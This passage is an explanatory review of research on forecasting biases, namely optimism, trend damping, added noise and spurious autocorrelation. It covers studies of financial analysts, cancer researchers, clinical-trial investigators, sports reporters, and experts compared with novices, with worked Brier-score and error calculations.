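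Guedj and Bouchaud (2005), in *Experts' earning forecasts*, likewise found that the bias shrank steadily as the earnings announcement approached. It was smaller for large companies, and very small around 1994 and 2003. They considered both psychological causes and institutional ones, such as analysts' employers benefiting from rising markets. The shrinking bias fits either kind of cause, since analysts don't want to publish an unreliable estimate just before the true number comes out. Van Binsbergen and colleagues found that companies with the most inflated forecasts were more likely to issue new shares. Their managers may have been taking advantage of the optimism, but this doesn't explain why analysts were optimistic.

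Analysts might also forecast too high because they extrapolate too much. *The Naive Extrapolation Hypothesis and the Rosy-Gloomy Forecasts* (2014) found that they overestimated the long-term growth of most firms for most of the period from 1981 to 2011. Their forecasts followed firms' past performance and did not allow for competition wearing down exceptional results, which is the reverse of trend damping. Forecasts for firms that have been doing badly can help distinguish extrapolation from optimism. Analysts who extrapolate will expect the poor results to continue and tend to forecast too low, while optimists will forecast too high for these firms too.

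How analysts react to news is better evidence of a preference. *Refining financial analysts' forecasts by predicting earnings forecast errors* (Fedyk, 2017) cites Easterwood and Nutt (1999), who suggested that analysts react too little to bad news and too much to good news. This pattern is closer to the profit and loss comparison than a high average is, because it depends on whether the news is welcome. But an analyst who wanted to please an employer would react the same way, so the pattern doesn't separate optimism from incentives.

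Researchers disagree about whether experience helps, and most of the dispute concerns accuracy in general. Fedyk reports that Clement (1999) found analysts forecast more accurately when they had more experience, worked for a larger employer or followed fewer companies. Jacob, Lys and Neale (1999), in *Expertise in Forecasting Performance of Security Analysts*, found a link between experience and accuracy, but it disappeared when they controlled for analysts' aptitude for forecasting particular companies.

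Both findings could be correct. If analysts who forecast a company badly soon stop covering it, those who have covered it for ten years will be more accurate than newcomers, even if none of them has improved with practice.

Later studies have not settled the matter. *The Effect of Experience on Security Analyst Underreaction* (Mikhail, Walther and Willis, 2003) found that analysts made better use of a company's past earnings the longer they had followed it. Fedyk found that the tendency of analysts' errors to persist from one quarter to the next did not vary systematically with experience. Pandes (2013) found that experienced analysts were more overconfident than inexperienced ones, particularly about companies whose prospects were hard to judge. Overconfidence is different from optimism, since an analyst can be too sure of a gloomy forecast. Analysts could also learn how one quarter's earnings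 bear on the next and still make optimistic forecasts.

### Cancer researchers and replications

The Brier score, which Atanasov and Himmelstein used to compare tournament forecasters, has a simple formula:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Someone who gives an event a 75% chance scores 0.0625 if it happens and 0.5625 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time, which makes 0.25 a convenient benchmark for knowing nothing.

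Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a 75% chance, a forecaster who says 75% has an expected score of 0.1875. If she says 90% to sound encouraging, her expected score is worse, at 0.21. Researchers call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked 138 experts and 58 trainees to forecast whether six experiments on tumours in mice would replicate. The experiments were the first six in the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which was repeating well-known studies. Participants gave the chance that each replication would again be statistically significant in the same direction, and the chance that its effect would be at least as large as the original. On average, the experts gave a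 75% chance of significance and a 50% chance of an equal or larger effect. Five of the replications had reported results, and none had succeeded on either measure. The experts' mean Brier score for significance was 0.55, much worse than if they had answered 50% every time.

The study also compared forecasts inside and outside each expert's own area. The researchers had found the experts by searching for papers that cited or closely resembled one of the original studies. Each expert then forecast the results of three studies, usually including some that had not led to their invitation. Experts gave a 75% or higher chance of significance in 63% of forecasts in their own area, compared with 51% elsewhere (a difference of 12 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 2 to 22). Their mean Brier score was 0.61 in their own area and 0.52 elsewhere, but the confidence interval for that difference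 was −0.01 to 0.15, so there may be no real difference. For effect size, the scores were nearly the same (0.27 and 0.25).

We can learn little from these scores about whether the experts could tell good studies from bad ones. No replication succeeded, so o was 0 every time and each forecast's score was p². More optimistic forecasters were therefore bound to score worse, but they would have scored better if all five replications had succeeded, whether or not they knew more. Only about 6% of the invited experts took part, and critics have questioned how faithfully the project repeated the original methods. Some experts may have judged the original findings correctly but overestimated how easily another laboratory could reproduce them.

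General standing in the field went with less optimism, unlike closeness to a particular study, which went with more. On the three studies that both groups forecast, experts were less optimistic about significance than trainees and more accurate, with a mean Brier score of 0.43 against 0.51. Experts with a higher h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers a scientist has written, also gave lower and so more accurate forecasts, although the correlation was weak (−0.18).

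### Investigators on their own trials

People who run clinical trials know their own projects better than anyone, and they have an obvious preference about how things turn out. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, surveyed 740 lead investigators within about six months of their registering a new trial. The investigators gave the chance that the main result would be statistically significant in favour of the treatment, that they would recruit as many patients as planned, and that the trial would close by its registered date. The researchers then waited to see what happened:

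| Event | Trials with a known outcome | Average forecast | How often it happened | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive main result | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 |
| Closing on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 |

The closing-date forecasts are the clearest evidence that the investigators weren't just repeating a plan. The registered date was the plan, and the survey asked how likely they were to meet it, so they could have answered 20% without changing the date.

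The part of the Brier score that comes from a shared bias is the square of the gap between the average forecast and the actual frequency. For closing dates, it is 0.588², or about 0.35, which is two-thirds of the score. The share is about a third for recruitment and only a tenth for the main result. Where the investigators did badly, much of their error came from this shared bias, which averaging their forecasts would not have removed.

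The investigators had some ability to predict their trials' results. In a randomly chosen pair of trials, one with a positive result and one without, the investigator of the positive trial had given the higher forecast about 76% of the time. For closing dates the figure was 55%, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. Anyone could have forecast closing dates more accurately by using the share of trials that finish on time in a large set of comparable trials, which was 27.3%. Giving that forecast for every trial would have scored 0.14.

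Even so, the investigators' private beliefs may have been more realistic than their answers. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues suggest that some may have wanted to project confidence or felt they ought to sound hopeful about their own trials. The investigators weren't paid for accuracy, and only 16.7% of those invited replied. The sample of finished trials may also be unusual. Forecasts of recruitment and closing dates were somewhat more accurate in the 104 trials for which all three outcomes were known. A modest selection effect could not explain a gap of nearly 59 percentage points on closing dates, but the survey can't show how much of that gap came from real optimism rather than a wish to appear confident or hopeful.

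### Does knowledge bring attachment?

If knowing a subject makes people fond of it, experts may be more prone to optimism than outsiders. The trial survey can't test this, because no outsiders forecast the same trials. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues cite a study of three neurology trials in which people helping to run the trials were no more optimistic about the treatments than independent experts were. This is the relevant comparison, and it doesn't support the idea, though it covers only three trials.

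Sport provides a cleaner measure of bias, because one team's win is another's loss. Before the 2014 American football season, the broadcaster ESPN asked the reporter covering each of the 32 teams to predict that team's record. Each team played 16 games, so the predictions should have averaged 8 wins. They averaged 8.93, as Love, Kopeć and Guest (2015) point out in *Optimism Bias in Fans and Sports Reporters*. The predictions correlated at 0.62 with the actual results, hardly better than the 0.59 obtained by assuming that every team would repeat its previous season's record.

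The reporters may have grown attached to their teams, or they may have known more about their own team's new players than about other teams'. Love and colleagues' survey of 1,116 fans is more informative about preference because it included people who disliked a team as well as people who supported it. Fans predicted an average of 9.59 wins for their favourite team and 6.10 for the team they liked least. Supporters and detractors differed by 6.6 wins for the Cincinnati Bengals, but by only 0.7 for the Denver Broncos. This comparison comes close to relabelling a series, since both groups were forecasting the same team's season. However, some fans may have chosen a favourite because they expected it to win.

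Fans who correctly answered a question about the rules were less neutral, with a wider gap between their forecasts for favourite and disliked teams (10.30 wins against 6.10). But the question was easy (86% got it right), and those who got it wrong may have cared less about football or answered carelessly to collect the 25-cent payment. Caring more might therefore explain both the knowledge and the wider gap.

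The same ambiguity affects the cancer forecasts. Scientists tend to cite and build on findings they already believe, so the experts may have entered an area because they were hopeful about it, rather than become hopeful because of what they knew. Their knowledge might even have tempered their hopes, as the lower forecasts from experts with a higher h-index suggest. The behavioural scientists who forecast the effects of nudges fit this pattern too, since the most experienced overestimated the effects less than novices did.

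On this evidence, people with a stake in an outcome often forecast too favourably, and expertise does not reliably prevent this. The evidence that learning about a field creates the attachment is much weaker. It comes mainly from a 12-point difference among cancer researchers, in a set of five experiments that all had the same result, and from groups who had chosen their own subjects or teams. A stronger test would assign people to topics at random and record their forecasts before and after some months of work on them.

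## Added noise and spurious autocorrelation

Optimism bias requires an outcome that someone prefers, and trend damping requires a trend. The other two errors can appear in a series that has neither. Suppose the helpline at Ines's firm takes 100 calls in an average month, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 10, and one month's calls don't help her predict the next month's. She should then forecast 100 for each of the next six months. Some months will be busy and others quiet, but she can't know which, so a forecast of 109 for April would be in the wrong direction about half the time.

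But six identical figures look nothing like the firm's records, so she may be tempted to write 104, 93, 101, 109, 95 and 98, an error called added noise. If she instead forecasts 108 for next month because this month's figure was 120, she is wrongly assuming that a busy month for these calls tends to be followed by another. This error is called spurious autocorrelation.

### Forecasts that look like the data

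According to *Order effects in judgmental forecasting* (Theocharis and Harvey, 2015), Harvey (1995) and Harvey, Ewart and West (1997) found that people add noise to a sequence of forecasts in proportion to the noise in the data, so noisier series lead to more jagged forecasts. Harvey's explanation was that people want their forecasts to look representative of the series, and they may add the noise deliberately or unthinkingly. *Human judgment*, a textbook chapter on demand forecasting, similarly explains the 1997 finding by saying that people add variation because a flat line of forecasts looks odd next to a jagged record of demand.

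Reimers and Harvey (2022), in *Bars, lines and points*, measured the effect in two experiments with more than 2,100 people. Each participant saw a single graph of 50 past sales figures and clicked to forecast the next eight. The graphs had one of five trend shapes, all rising in the first experiment and all falling in the second. Random noise around the trend had a standard deviation of either 3 or 10 pixels. Removing people who made outlying forecasts left 856 participants in the first experiment and 783 in the second.

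The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's eight forecasts and measured how far the forecasts scattered around it. Forecasts that all lay on a straight line would score zero, even if the line was far too low, so the measure excludes damping and optimism. People who saw the noisier series scattered their forecasts much more. After the researchers allowed for trend shape and graph type, the noise in the series explained 37% of the remaining variation in scatter in the first experiment and 31% in the second. Careless clicking must have caused some of the scatter, but it presumably affected smooth and noisy series equally.

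The type of graph had a much smaller effect. Bar charts led to more scatter than graphs of separate points, but only when the series was noisy. Reimers and Harvey suggest that bars draw attention to the variability around the trend.

In the bar-chart experiments, people added noise even though they were asked to forecast as accurately as possible and offered bonuses for accuracy. This suggests that the noise doesn't arise only because participants misunderstand the task and draw a realistic future instead of forecasting each value. That misunderstanding could easily happen in some experiments, though. Theocharis and Harvey, for instance, asked people to click where they expected future points to appear.

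Noise may also build up from one forecast to the next. Bolger and Harvey proposed in 1993 that people start their first forecast from the last data point and each later one from the forecast they have just made. Each forecast would then contain the random errors of all the earlier ones. If every step adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 6, and people don't move back towards the average, the accumulated error after five steps has a standard deviation of about 13.4 (the square root of 5 × 36). In a series without a trend, people do move part of the way back at each step, so the build-up would be smaller.

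Theocharis and Harvey reasoned that people could avoid this build-up by forecasting the most distant period first. In their first experiment, 120 students who had passed statistics courses saw four series of 35 points each and forecast the next five. Some worked forwards from the first period, while others began with the fifth and then filled in the rest. Across this experiment and a second one, beginning with the furthest period made forecasts more accurate, especially at longer horizons, as we would expect if noise accumulates. However, under-adjustment would also accumulate in a series with a trend, because each forecast would be a little too close to the one before. Some of the gain may have come from less damping.

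### What the scatter costs

A common measure of accuracy is the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error. If Ines forecasts 100 calls every month, hers is 10, the standard deviation of the calls themselves. If her forecasts scatter around 100 with a standard deviation of 6, and the scatter is unrelated to what happens, it becomes

√(10² + 6²) = √136 ≈ 11.7

Her typical error is about 17% larger, although her average forecast is still exactly right. If her forecasts varied as much as the calls, with a standard deviation of 10, her typical error would rise to √200, or about 14.1. So her forecasts become less accurate as their variability approaches that of the calls.

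A smooth forecast can still follow a trend or a seasonal pattern. For a series with a steady trend, the best forecasts lie on a sloping line. If the helpline is busy every January, Ines should forecast a peak every January. Her forecasts should vary exactly as much as the predictable part of the series does.

People are not very good at recognising the predictable part. *Human judgment* warns that forecasters easily see chance patterns in a graph. Ines might notice that every third month has been busy and draw peaks accordingly. Reimers and Harvey's measure would count her jagged line as noise, even though she was following a mistaken rule rather than adding random variation. We would have to ask her for the same forecasts again to find out which she was doing.

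### Scatter, inconsistency and disagreement

Suppose Ines forecasts three months of calls on Monday and again on Thursday, having forgotten her first answers, and her colleague Tomas makes his own forecasts on Monday:

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, Monday | 104 | 93 | 101 |
| Ines, Thursday | 97 | 103 | 100 |
| Tomas, Monday | 108 | 108 | 108 |

Ines's Monday forecasts go up and down from month to month, which is variation within one person's sequence. Her forecast for February rises by 10 between Monday and Thursday, although she has learned nothing new, which is inconsistency across occasions. She also disagrees with Tomas, whose forecasts don't vary within the sequence but are 8 too high every month, so smooth forecasts can still be inaccurate.

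If Ines had believed in a busy third month, she would have drawn the same peaks on both days, and her forecasts would have been jagged but consistent. But Tomas might draw a flat line at 108 today and another at 94 next week, and nobody who saw only one of these lines would suspect him of inconsistency.

Reimers and Harvey could measure scatter from a single sequence per person, but measuring inconsistency requires giving the same people the same cases twice. *Reliability of actual and predicted judgments across time* used this method, though not for forecasts. Thirty-three undergraduates rated how acceptable it would be to build each of 50 hypothetical public utility plants, then rated them again two weeks later. The two sets of ratings agreed significantly better than chance, but even quite inconsistent people would achieve that.

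Disagreement is the easiest kind to measure, because it only requires several people's forecasts of the same thing. A survey that asks each AI researcher once when general AI will arrive can show only this kind, and it can't separate lasting differences of opinion from answers that would have been different a week later.

The remedies also differ. Ines can remove scatter within a sequence by drawing a smooth line through her own forecasts. She can reduce her inconsistency by averaging Monday's and Thursday's figures. *Human judgment* advises companies to average several people's independent forecasts. This reduces random error from all these sources, but not the effect of a shared belief that the third month will be busy.

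### Persistence and the last value

The simplest kind of autocorrelation is first-order, in which each value depends directly only on the one before it. The series follows the rule

next value = mean + φ × (last value − mean) + new random variation

where φ (phi) is the autocorrelation. This φ is a different quantity from the damping parameter in Gardner and McKenzie's forecasts, although statisticians use the same letter for both. Nobody can predict the new random variation, so the best forecast h periods ahead is

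forecast = mean + φ^h × (last value − mean)

The helpline's mean is 100 calls and its latest figure is 120. If months are independent, φ is 0 and the forecast is 100. If φ were 0.4, the forecasts for the next three months would be 108, 103.2 and 101.3, and by the fifth month the forecast would be within half a call of the mean.

We can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the autocorrelation a forecaster assumes. A forecast of 108 is 8 above the mean, and the last value was 20 above it, so the implied φ is 8/20, or 0.4. If calls are independent, all of this autocorrelation is spurious.

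A single forecast of 108 could equally well be random variation, so we need several forecasts. Suppose that after months with 120, 90, 110 and 80 calls, Ines forecasts 111, 95, 101 and 94. A φ of 0.4 fits these forecasts best and would have given 108, 96, 104 and 92. The differences of +3, −1, −3 and +2 are her added noise. With enough forecasts, researchers can measure both errors in the same person.

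In a series with a trend, autocorrelation applies to the last value's distance from the trend line instead of its distance from the mean. Kettle sales in month eight were 2 below the line, so if Ines assumed a φ of 0.4, she would lower her forecast for month nine by 0.8, from 132 to 131.2. Spurious autocorrelation can therefore explain only a small part of the gap between the line and her actual forecast of 128.

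### Can people recognise autocorrelation?

Reimers and Harvey (2011) ran four experiments on this in *Sensitivity to autocorrelation in judgmental time series forecasting*. In the first, each participant forecast from 12 series with different degrees of autocorrelation. Participants were sensitive to the real autocorrelation, but when the values were independent, they still forecast as if there were positive autocorrelation.

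This error, like the trend damping found in early work, could have come from the mixture of series that each person saw in the session. In the second experiment and a follow-up, each person therefore forecast from only one series, and the researchers compared people who had seen different ones. The results were similar, so people can assume persistence without seeing persistent series in the session.

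The last experiment varied the series that people saw beforehand, and their forecasts depended on the characteristics of those earlier series as well as on the one in view. Reimers and Harvey conclude that people start with an expectation based on past experience and revise it when they examine the data. They call this process "pseudo-Bayesian" because it resembles Bayesian updating, which combines a prior belief with new evidence, weighting each by its reliability. Harvey and Reimers later gave the same kind of adaptive account of trend damping.

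A Bayesian forecaster would also assume some autocorrelation in a series that has none. Suppose that, in Ines's experience, φ is typically about 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2 from one series to another. She now looks at 50 months of helpline calls and measures an autocorrelation of exactly zero. An estimate from 50 values has a standard error of about 1/√50, or 0.14, so the true φ could easily be somewhat above zero. Weighting each source by its precision (one divided by its variance) gives

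(25 × 0.3 + 50 × 0) / (25 + 50) = 0.1

She should forecast 102 after a month of 120 calls. With 200 months of data, the answer would fall to about 0.03 and her forecast to just under 101. It is therefore hard to call forecasters irrational for assuming a little autocorrelation in a short series, but the assumption is harder to justify in a longer one.

The older explanation is again anchoring and adjustment, in which people start from the last value and adjust too little towards the mean. This explains why people see persistence in independent series, including when they have seen only one series. It doesn't by itself explain why earlier series affect the forecast, although people could both adjust too little and draw on the series they have just seen.

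*Demand Forecasting Behavior*, a laboratory study of forecasts from time series, found that forecasters reacted too much to their errors in relatively stable environments and too little in relatively unstable ones. This pattern is harder to explain by simple under-adjustment. In a stable environment like the helpline, where the average stays at 100, a month of 120 calls is no reason to change the forecast. If the average itself often shifted, 120 might be the new normal, and the forecast should move most of the way there. Someone who always moved halfway would make both mistakes. Staying too close to the last value could explain only the overreaction, and staying too close to the previous forecast could explain only the underreaction. The forecasters lost more accuracy in stable environments than in unstable ones.

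### When the display changes the forecast

How much people rely on the last value also depends on how the data are displayed. Reimers and Harvey's 2022 paper describes earlier experiments with annual numbers of hurricanes, in which people forecast closer to the last observation when a line joined the points than when the points were separate. The line doesn't change the data, but expectations learned from real series could still explain the difference, because people also learn from how others draw graphs. Share prices and exchange rates, for example, almost always appear as lines. A line might therefore suggest that the quantity varies continuously and that neighbouring values should be similar.

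*Adaptive Anchoring Model* (Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 1,620 people each forecast the next value in a series of average monthly earnings at a company over about four years. Some people saw the whole series at once, and others saw its values one at a time. Those who saw the values one at a time relied more on recent ones and made more accurate forecasts.

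This doesn't mean that relying on recent values is generally a good idea. Two of the three kinds of series had a steady trend, so the latest value was a better guide to the next one than the average was. The third had no trend but hardly varied, with a mean of £3,500 and a standard deviation of about £3, so repeating the last figure would have added almost no error. For the helpline, repeating the last figure would give a root mean squared error of 14.1, the same as adding noise with a standard deviation of 10. Ines gets her figures one month at a time, so her experience is closer to that of the participants who relied more on the latest value.

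### Why only one error has a defence

Petropoulos and colleagues defended assuming autocorrelation because many real series have some. A forecaster who assumed it in a typical sales record might therefore do well.

We can calculate how well. Let ρ (rho) be the true autocorrelation, φ the one a forecaster assumes and s the standard deviation of any noise she adds. For a series with a variance of 100, the expected squared error of a forecast one month ahead is

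100 × (1 − ρ²) + 100 × (φ − ρ)² + s²

The first term is the part nobody can predict from past values. The second is the error added by assuming the wrong autocorrelation, and the third is the error added by noise in the forecasts. The table compares three forecasters: one who always forecasts the mean, one who always assumes a φ of 0.4, and one who knows the true autocorrelation but adds noise with a standard deviation of 6.

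| True autocorrelation | Always forecasts the mean | Always assumes 0.4 | Knows the truth, adds noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 116 | 136 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 100 | 132 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 84 | 120 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 68 | 100 |

Assuming an autocorrelation of 0.4 adds 16 points to the error when the values are independent, but it beats forecasting the mean whenever the true autocorrelation is above 0.2. So whether the assumption is a mistake depends on which series the forecaster usually meets. Someone who moved from forecasting stock levels, which carry over from month to month, to lottery sales might keep an assumption that had improved her earlier forecasts but made her new ones worse.

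Added noise raises the third forecaster's squared error by 36 points at every level of autocorrelation. No change of environment would alter that, because any variation that helped to predict the outcomes would be information, not noise. The result also doesn't depend on squaring the errors. When the calls and the scatter both follow a bell curve, Ines's average absolute error rises from about 8.0 to 9.3, again by 17%.

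She might reply that she wants to warn her manager that calls vary. That is a good reason to give a range, such as 80 to 120, which would contain about 95% of months if the calls follow a bell curve. A jagged line would imply that she knows which months will be busy, and she doesn't. If the manager wants to see how the helpline would cope with a realistic year, she could simulate hundreds of jagged years, as possible futures rather than forecasts, and count how often callers would have to wait.

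A contest can also give forecasters a reason to add noise. If 1,000 people forecast 100 and only the most accurate wins a prize, someone who guesses 109 has a better chance of winning alone, even though her expected error is larger. Reimers and Harvey offered a special bonus for the best forecasts in 2022, so a few participants may have gambled. This would not have helped, because the researchers scored forecasts by their distance from the trend line without noise.

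## Experts and novices given the same series

Most participants in the experiments on damping, noise and autocorrelation were students or online volunteers. We can't tell from their results whether Ines, who has planned kettle sales for fifteen years, would make smaller errors. A direct test would give her and a beginner the same series and compare their errors of each type. Around 2000, Onkal-Atay and colleagues complained that researchers had studied expertise too little, and direct comparisons are still scarce.

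### Four errors in two groups

In 2021, De Baets and Vanderheyden compared expert and novice forecasters on all four errors and found no significant difference in susceptibility. The errors also had no consistent relationship with cognitive style (a person's preferred way of handling information) or cognitive reflection (the habit of checking an answer that comes quickly to mind).

A 2017 poster by De Baets and Vanderheyden, *On (the lack of) individual differences in susceptibility to forecasting biases*, compared 50 experts with 64 novices. The experts were 36.6 years old on average and the novices 34.5, so age is unlikely to have hidden or created a difference between the groups. Each series rose or fell, had low or high noise, and represented gains or losses. The test statistics imply that every participant forecast all of these kinds of series.

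The poster has no definition of "expert". De Baets and Vanderheyden also recorded people's familiarity with forecasting, time spent on it at work and years of experience, and none of these mattered either. "Expert" therefore probably means someone who forecasts for a living, not someone with a record of accurate forecasts or training in statistics.

The poster and the article may not describe the same data. Both cover optimism, added noise and trend damping, but the poster's fourth error is overconfidence and the article's is spurious autocorrelation. The article may still use the same 114 people, since De Baets and Vanderheyden could have used forecasts they already had to work out the autocorrelation people assumed, or it may use a later or larger sample.

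On the poster, both groups added noise to their forecasts, and added more for noisier series. Participants forecast losses too low, as optimists would, but did not forecast gains too high. Harvey and Reimers found a similar asymmetry between profits and losses. A slight tendency to forecast everything low would explain this. If people shift every forecast down by 0.87 pixels and then move it 1.23 pixels towards the better outcome, profits end up 0.36 pixels above the trend line and losses 2.10 below it, as they did in Harvey and Reimers's experiment.

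The results for trends also depended on the label:

| Series | Error on the poster | What people expected, compared with the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Rising gains | Anti-damping | Gains grow faster |
| Falling gains | Damping | Gains shrink more slowly |
| Rising losses | Damping | Losses grow more slowly |
| Falling losses | Anti-damping | Losses shrink faster |

In every row, people expected something better than the trend implied. Optimism alone, without any damping, would produce the same table. Averaging the forecast slopes for gains and losses would cancel out the optimism, and any damping would then appear as an average slope flatter than the data. The article reports that trend damping was prevalent, but the poster alone gives little reason to think that people damped trends however the series was labelled.

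Experts and novices apparently differed only in the effect of trend. Errors were larger for rising series than for falling ones, and this effect was not the same in the two groups, though the poster doesn't give the direction of the difference. The difference could easily be due to chance. With separate tests for label, noise and trend, the probability of at least one significant result by chance is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. But trend matters most for damping, so this is an awkward exception to the claim that experts and novices forecast alike.

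The overconfidence figures can't be used to compare the groups, because the poster lists the same average confidence (58.38) and standard deviation (12.35) for both. Two groups would almost never match to two decimal places, so one pair of figures is probably a copying mistake.

### How large an advantage the study could miss

A non-significant difference is not the same as no difference. Researchers usually describe the sensitivity of such a comparison by the smallest true difference it would detect 80% of the time, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. They measure the difference in standard deviations, meaning the gap between the group averages divided by the typical spread between people in the same group. For 50 experts and 64 novices, it is

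d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/50 + 1/64) ≈ 0.53

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

To see what this means for trend damping, suppose that novices continue a trend at 80% of its true slope on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points from person to person. These figures are invented, though 80% is close to what Harvey and Reimers found for their steepest line under high noise. The table shows how often a study of this size would find a significant difference if experts damped less:

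| Experts' average slope | Share of the damping removed | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | One fifth | 18% |
| 86% | Three tenths | 35% |
| 90% | Half | 75% |
| 96% | Four fifths | 99% |

The study would almost certainly have detected a difference if expertise removed nearly all the damping, but it had only about a one in five chance of detecting one if expertise removed a fifth of it. Even if the two groups' averages had been identical, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would have extended about 0.37 standard deviations either side of zero. In this example, the data would still be compatible with experts who continue trends at 87% of their slope.

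Any advantage is also most likely to be small. In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, experience was associated with a reduction in bias of less than half. If experienced forecasters had a similar advantage, a study with groups of 50 and 64 people could well have missed it.

Imprecise measurement makes small advantages even harder to detect. A person's damping score comes from a limited number of forecasts, so some of the variation between scores is luck. If luck accounts for half of that variation, a true difference of 0.75 standard deviations would be measured as about 0.53.

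De Baets and Vanderheyden argued on the poster that everyone who forecasts could benefit from training on these errors, and that researchers can reasonably use students in experiments of this kind. The case for training requires only that both groups make the errors, even if one group makes more of them. The support for using students is weaker, because the novices were in their mid-thirties on average and the comparison could have missed moderate differences between the groups.

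### What the series leave out

One could object that the experts in these experiments can't use any of their knowledge, so it would be unsurprising if Ines forecast an anonymous graph of "gains" as badly as a beginner.

The reply is that the experiments test a habit of judgment that Ines would bring to any graph. This reply is most convincing for the error of adding noise to forecasts. Ines doesn't need to know anything about kettles to see that random variation makes forecasts worse, and she could have learned this in fifteen years of forecasting. If she adds as much noise to an anonymous series as a beginner does, she evidently hasn't learned it.

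The reply is less convincing for trend damping. If Ines has learned to expect a particular slope in kettle sales, she can use that expectation only when she knows the series is kettle sales. Testing her on an anonymous series can show whether experience has changed her general expectations about trends, but not whether it has improved her expectations about trends in her own trade.

The missing label may even make experts seem less optimistic than they really are. An experiment without real stakes could find Ines no more optimistic than a novice even if her forecasts at work are much too high.

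### Financial professionals and students

Finance offers the best test of this objection, because researchers have given professionals and students both anonymous and familiar series. In *Financial Forecasting in the Lab and the Field*, Bao, Corgnet and colleagues (2022) recruited certified financial analysts in Japan, with an average of more than ten years' experience, and students from an elite university. They paid participants for accuracy, which many earlier surveys of professional forecasters did not do.

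Participants completed four tasks. One used artificial random walks, series in which each value is the previous value plus an unpredictable change. Two used real American share prices without names or dates, one with 12 monthly values and the other with a year of daily values, much as analysts see them on their screens. In the last task, participants forecast Japan's Nikkei share index three to four weeks ahead and could use any information they liked. About three-quarters of the analysts had forecast the Nikkei at least once in the previous year.

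Analysts and elite students did not differ significantly across the three anonymous tasks combined. The students did better with the daily prices, even though that display was the most familiar to the analysts. The analysts did better on the Nikkei. Bao and colleagues had predicted this overall pattern, which supports the objection that anonymous series hide what experts can do.

The random-walk task comes closest to measuring one of the four errors, spurious autocorrelation. The changes in a random walk are independent, so someone who expects a rise to follow a rise is seeing autocorrelation that isn't there, in the changes rather than the values. The analysts were trained in probability and statistics but did no better than the students at this task. Similar scores could again come from different mistakes, since one person may expect a rise to continue and another may expect it to reverse.

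The Nikkei result concerns accuracy, which can improve without any change in bias. Bao and colleagues attribute the analysts' advantage to financial literacy rather than cognitive ability, after adding a group of students from a less selective university. They also point out that the analysts had extra tools, including paid services with live market data. Only 72% of the analysts who did the random-walk task also forecast the Nikkei, and if the less confident ones dropped out, the advantage would look larger than it is.

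Results from other finance studies differ on which group is more biased, partly because the studies measured different things. According to Bao and colleagues, Glaser and colleagues (2007) found that professionals and students were equally good at identifying a trend, but the professionals were more overconfident. Schwaiger and colleagues (2020) showed professionals and students graphs of share prices that had either fallen and then recovered or risen and then fallen. Both groups were more optimistic after a recovery, but the way the graph presented the history affected students more.

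Haigh and List (2005) found that Chicago traders showed more myopic loss aversion than students. People with this bias avoid a good long-term investment because they check it often and dislike each short-term loss. The bias affects decisions rather than forecasts, so a trader with strong myopic loss aversion could still make unbiased price forecasts.

Researchers have also studied probability forecasts of share prices and exchange rates. Onkal-Atay and colleagues, who cite Yates, McDaniel and Brown (1991) on share prices, conclude that expertise, contextual information and the features of the series all influence performance.

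They also describe a study by Wilkie-Thomson (1998) that complicates the objection about missing labels. Professional and academic currency forecasters beat statistical methods using only the same series as the models. They were skilled at chart analysis, which tries to predict prices from past prices alone. An anonymous series therefore doesn't remove every kind of expertise, and people who have practised reading graphs may keep an advantage. But the study compared the forecasters with statistical methods rather than novices, and beating a method doesn't show that a forecaster is free of any particular bias.

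### Predictions with the names left on

In sport, experts and novices can predict the same events, with both groups knowing what they are predicting. In *Expert and novice sensitivity to environmental regularities in predicting NFL games*, Montgomery and Lee (2021) compared 71 media experts with 1,700 online participants, each of whom predicted one week of the 2017 American football season. The experts got about 160 of the 256 games right on average. Montgomery and Lee built full-season records for the novices by combining the predictions of randomly chosen participants from each week, and these records averaged about 146 correct predictions. Always picking the home team would have given 140.

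They also examined how people used simple cues, such as which team was at home, which had the better record and which most media sources favoured. This resembles the question about autocorrelation, since forecasters can also rely too much or too little on the last value. The experts' predictions generally followed the real regularities almost optimally, while the novices' did not. This is evidence that expertise can change how people weigh information as well as how much they have. However, the media consensus is a poor cue for this purpose because the experts' own picks helped to form it.

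Knowing the subject doesn't always make forecasts more accurate. Scimex's *Experts appear no better at predicting future social trends than the rest* describes two tournaments in which social scientists forecast trends such as political polarisation and well-being for a year. On average, they were no more accurate than simple statistical models or the combined forecasts of a sample of the public, although those with relevant expertise did better. Averaging the public's forecasts removes noise, so the comparison doesn't show that a typical member of the public forecasts as well as a typical social scientist. It also doesn't separate bias from other errors.

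### Differences between individuals

De Baets and Vanderheyden's other null result, on cognitive reflection, is harder to reconcile with the rest of the literature. *Judgmental forecasting: Cognitive reflection and decision speed* reports that people who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection tended to make smaller errors in forecasting time series, even after controlling for intelligence. Comerford (2024), in *Cognitive reflection, arithmetic ability and financial literacy independently predict both inflation expectations*, also found that reflection predicted how accurately people forecast inflation.

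These studies measured total error, while De Baets and Vanderheyden measured particular biases. Reflective people could be slightly less prone to several errors, with each difference too small to detect but the total large enough to matter. A study of 114 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.26 and would often miss weaker ones. Reflective people might also avoid mistakes other than the four biases, such as misreading the scale of the graph.

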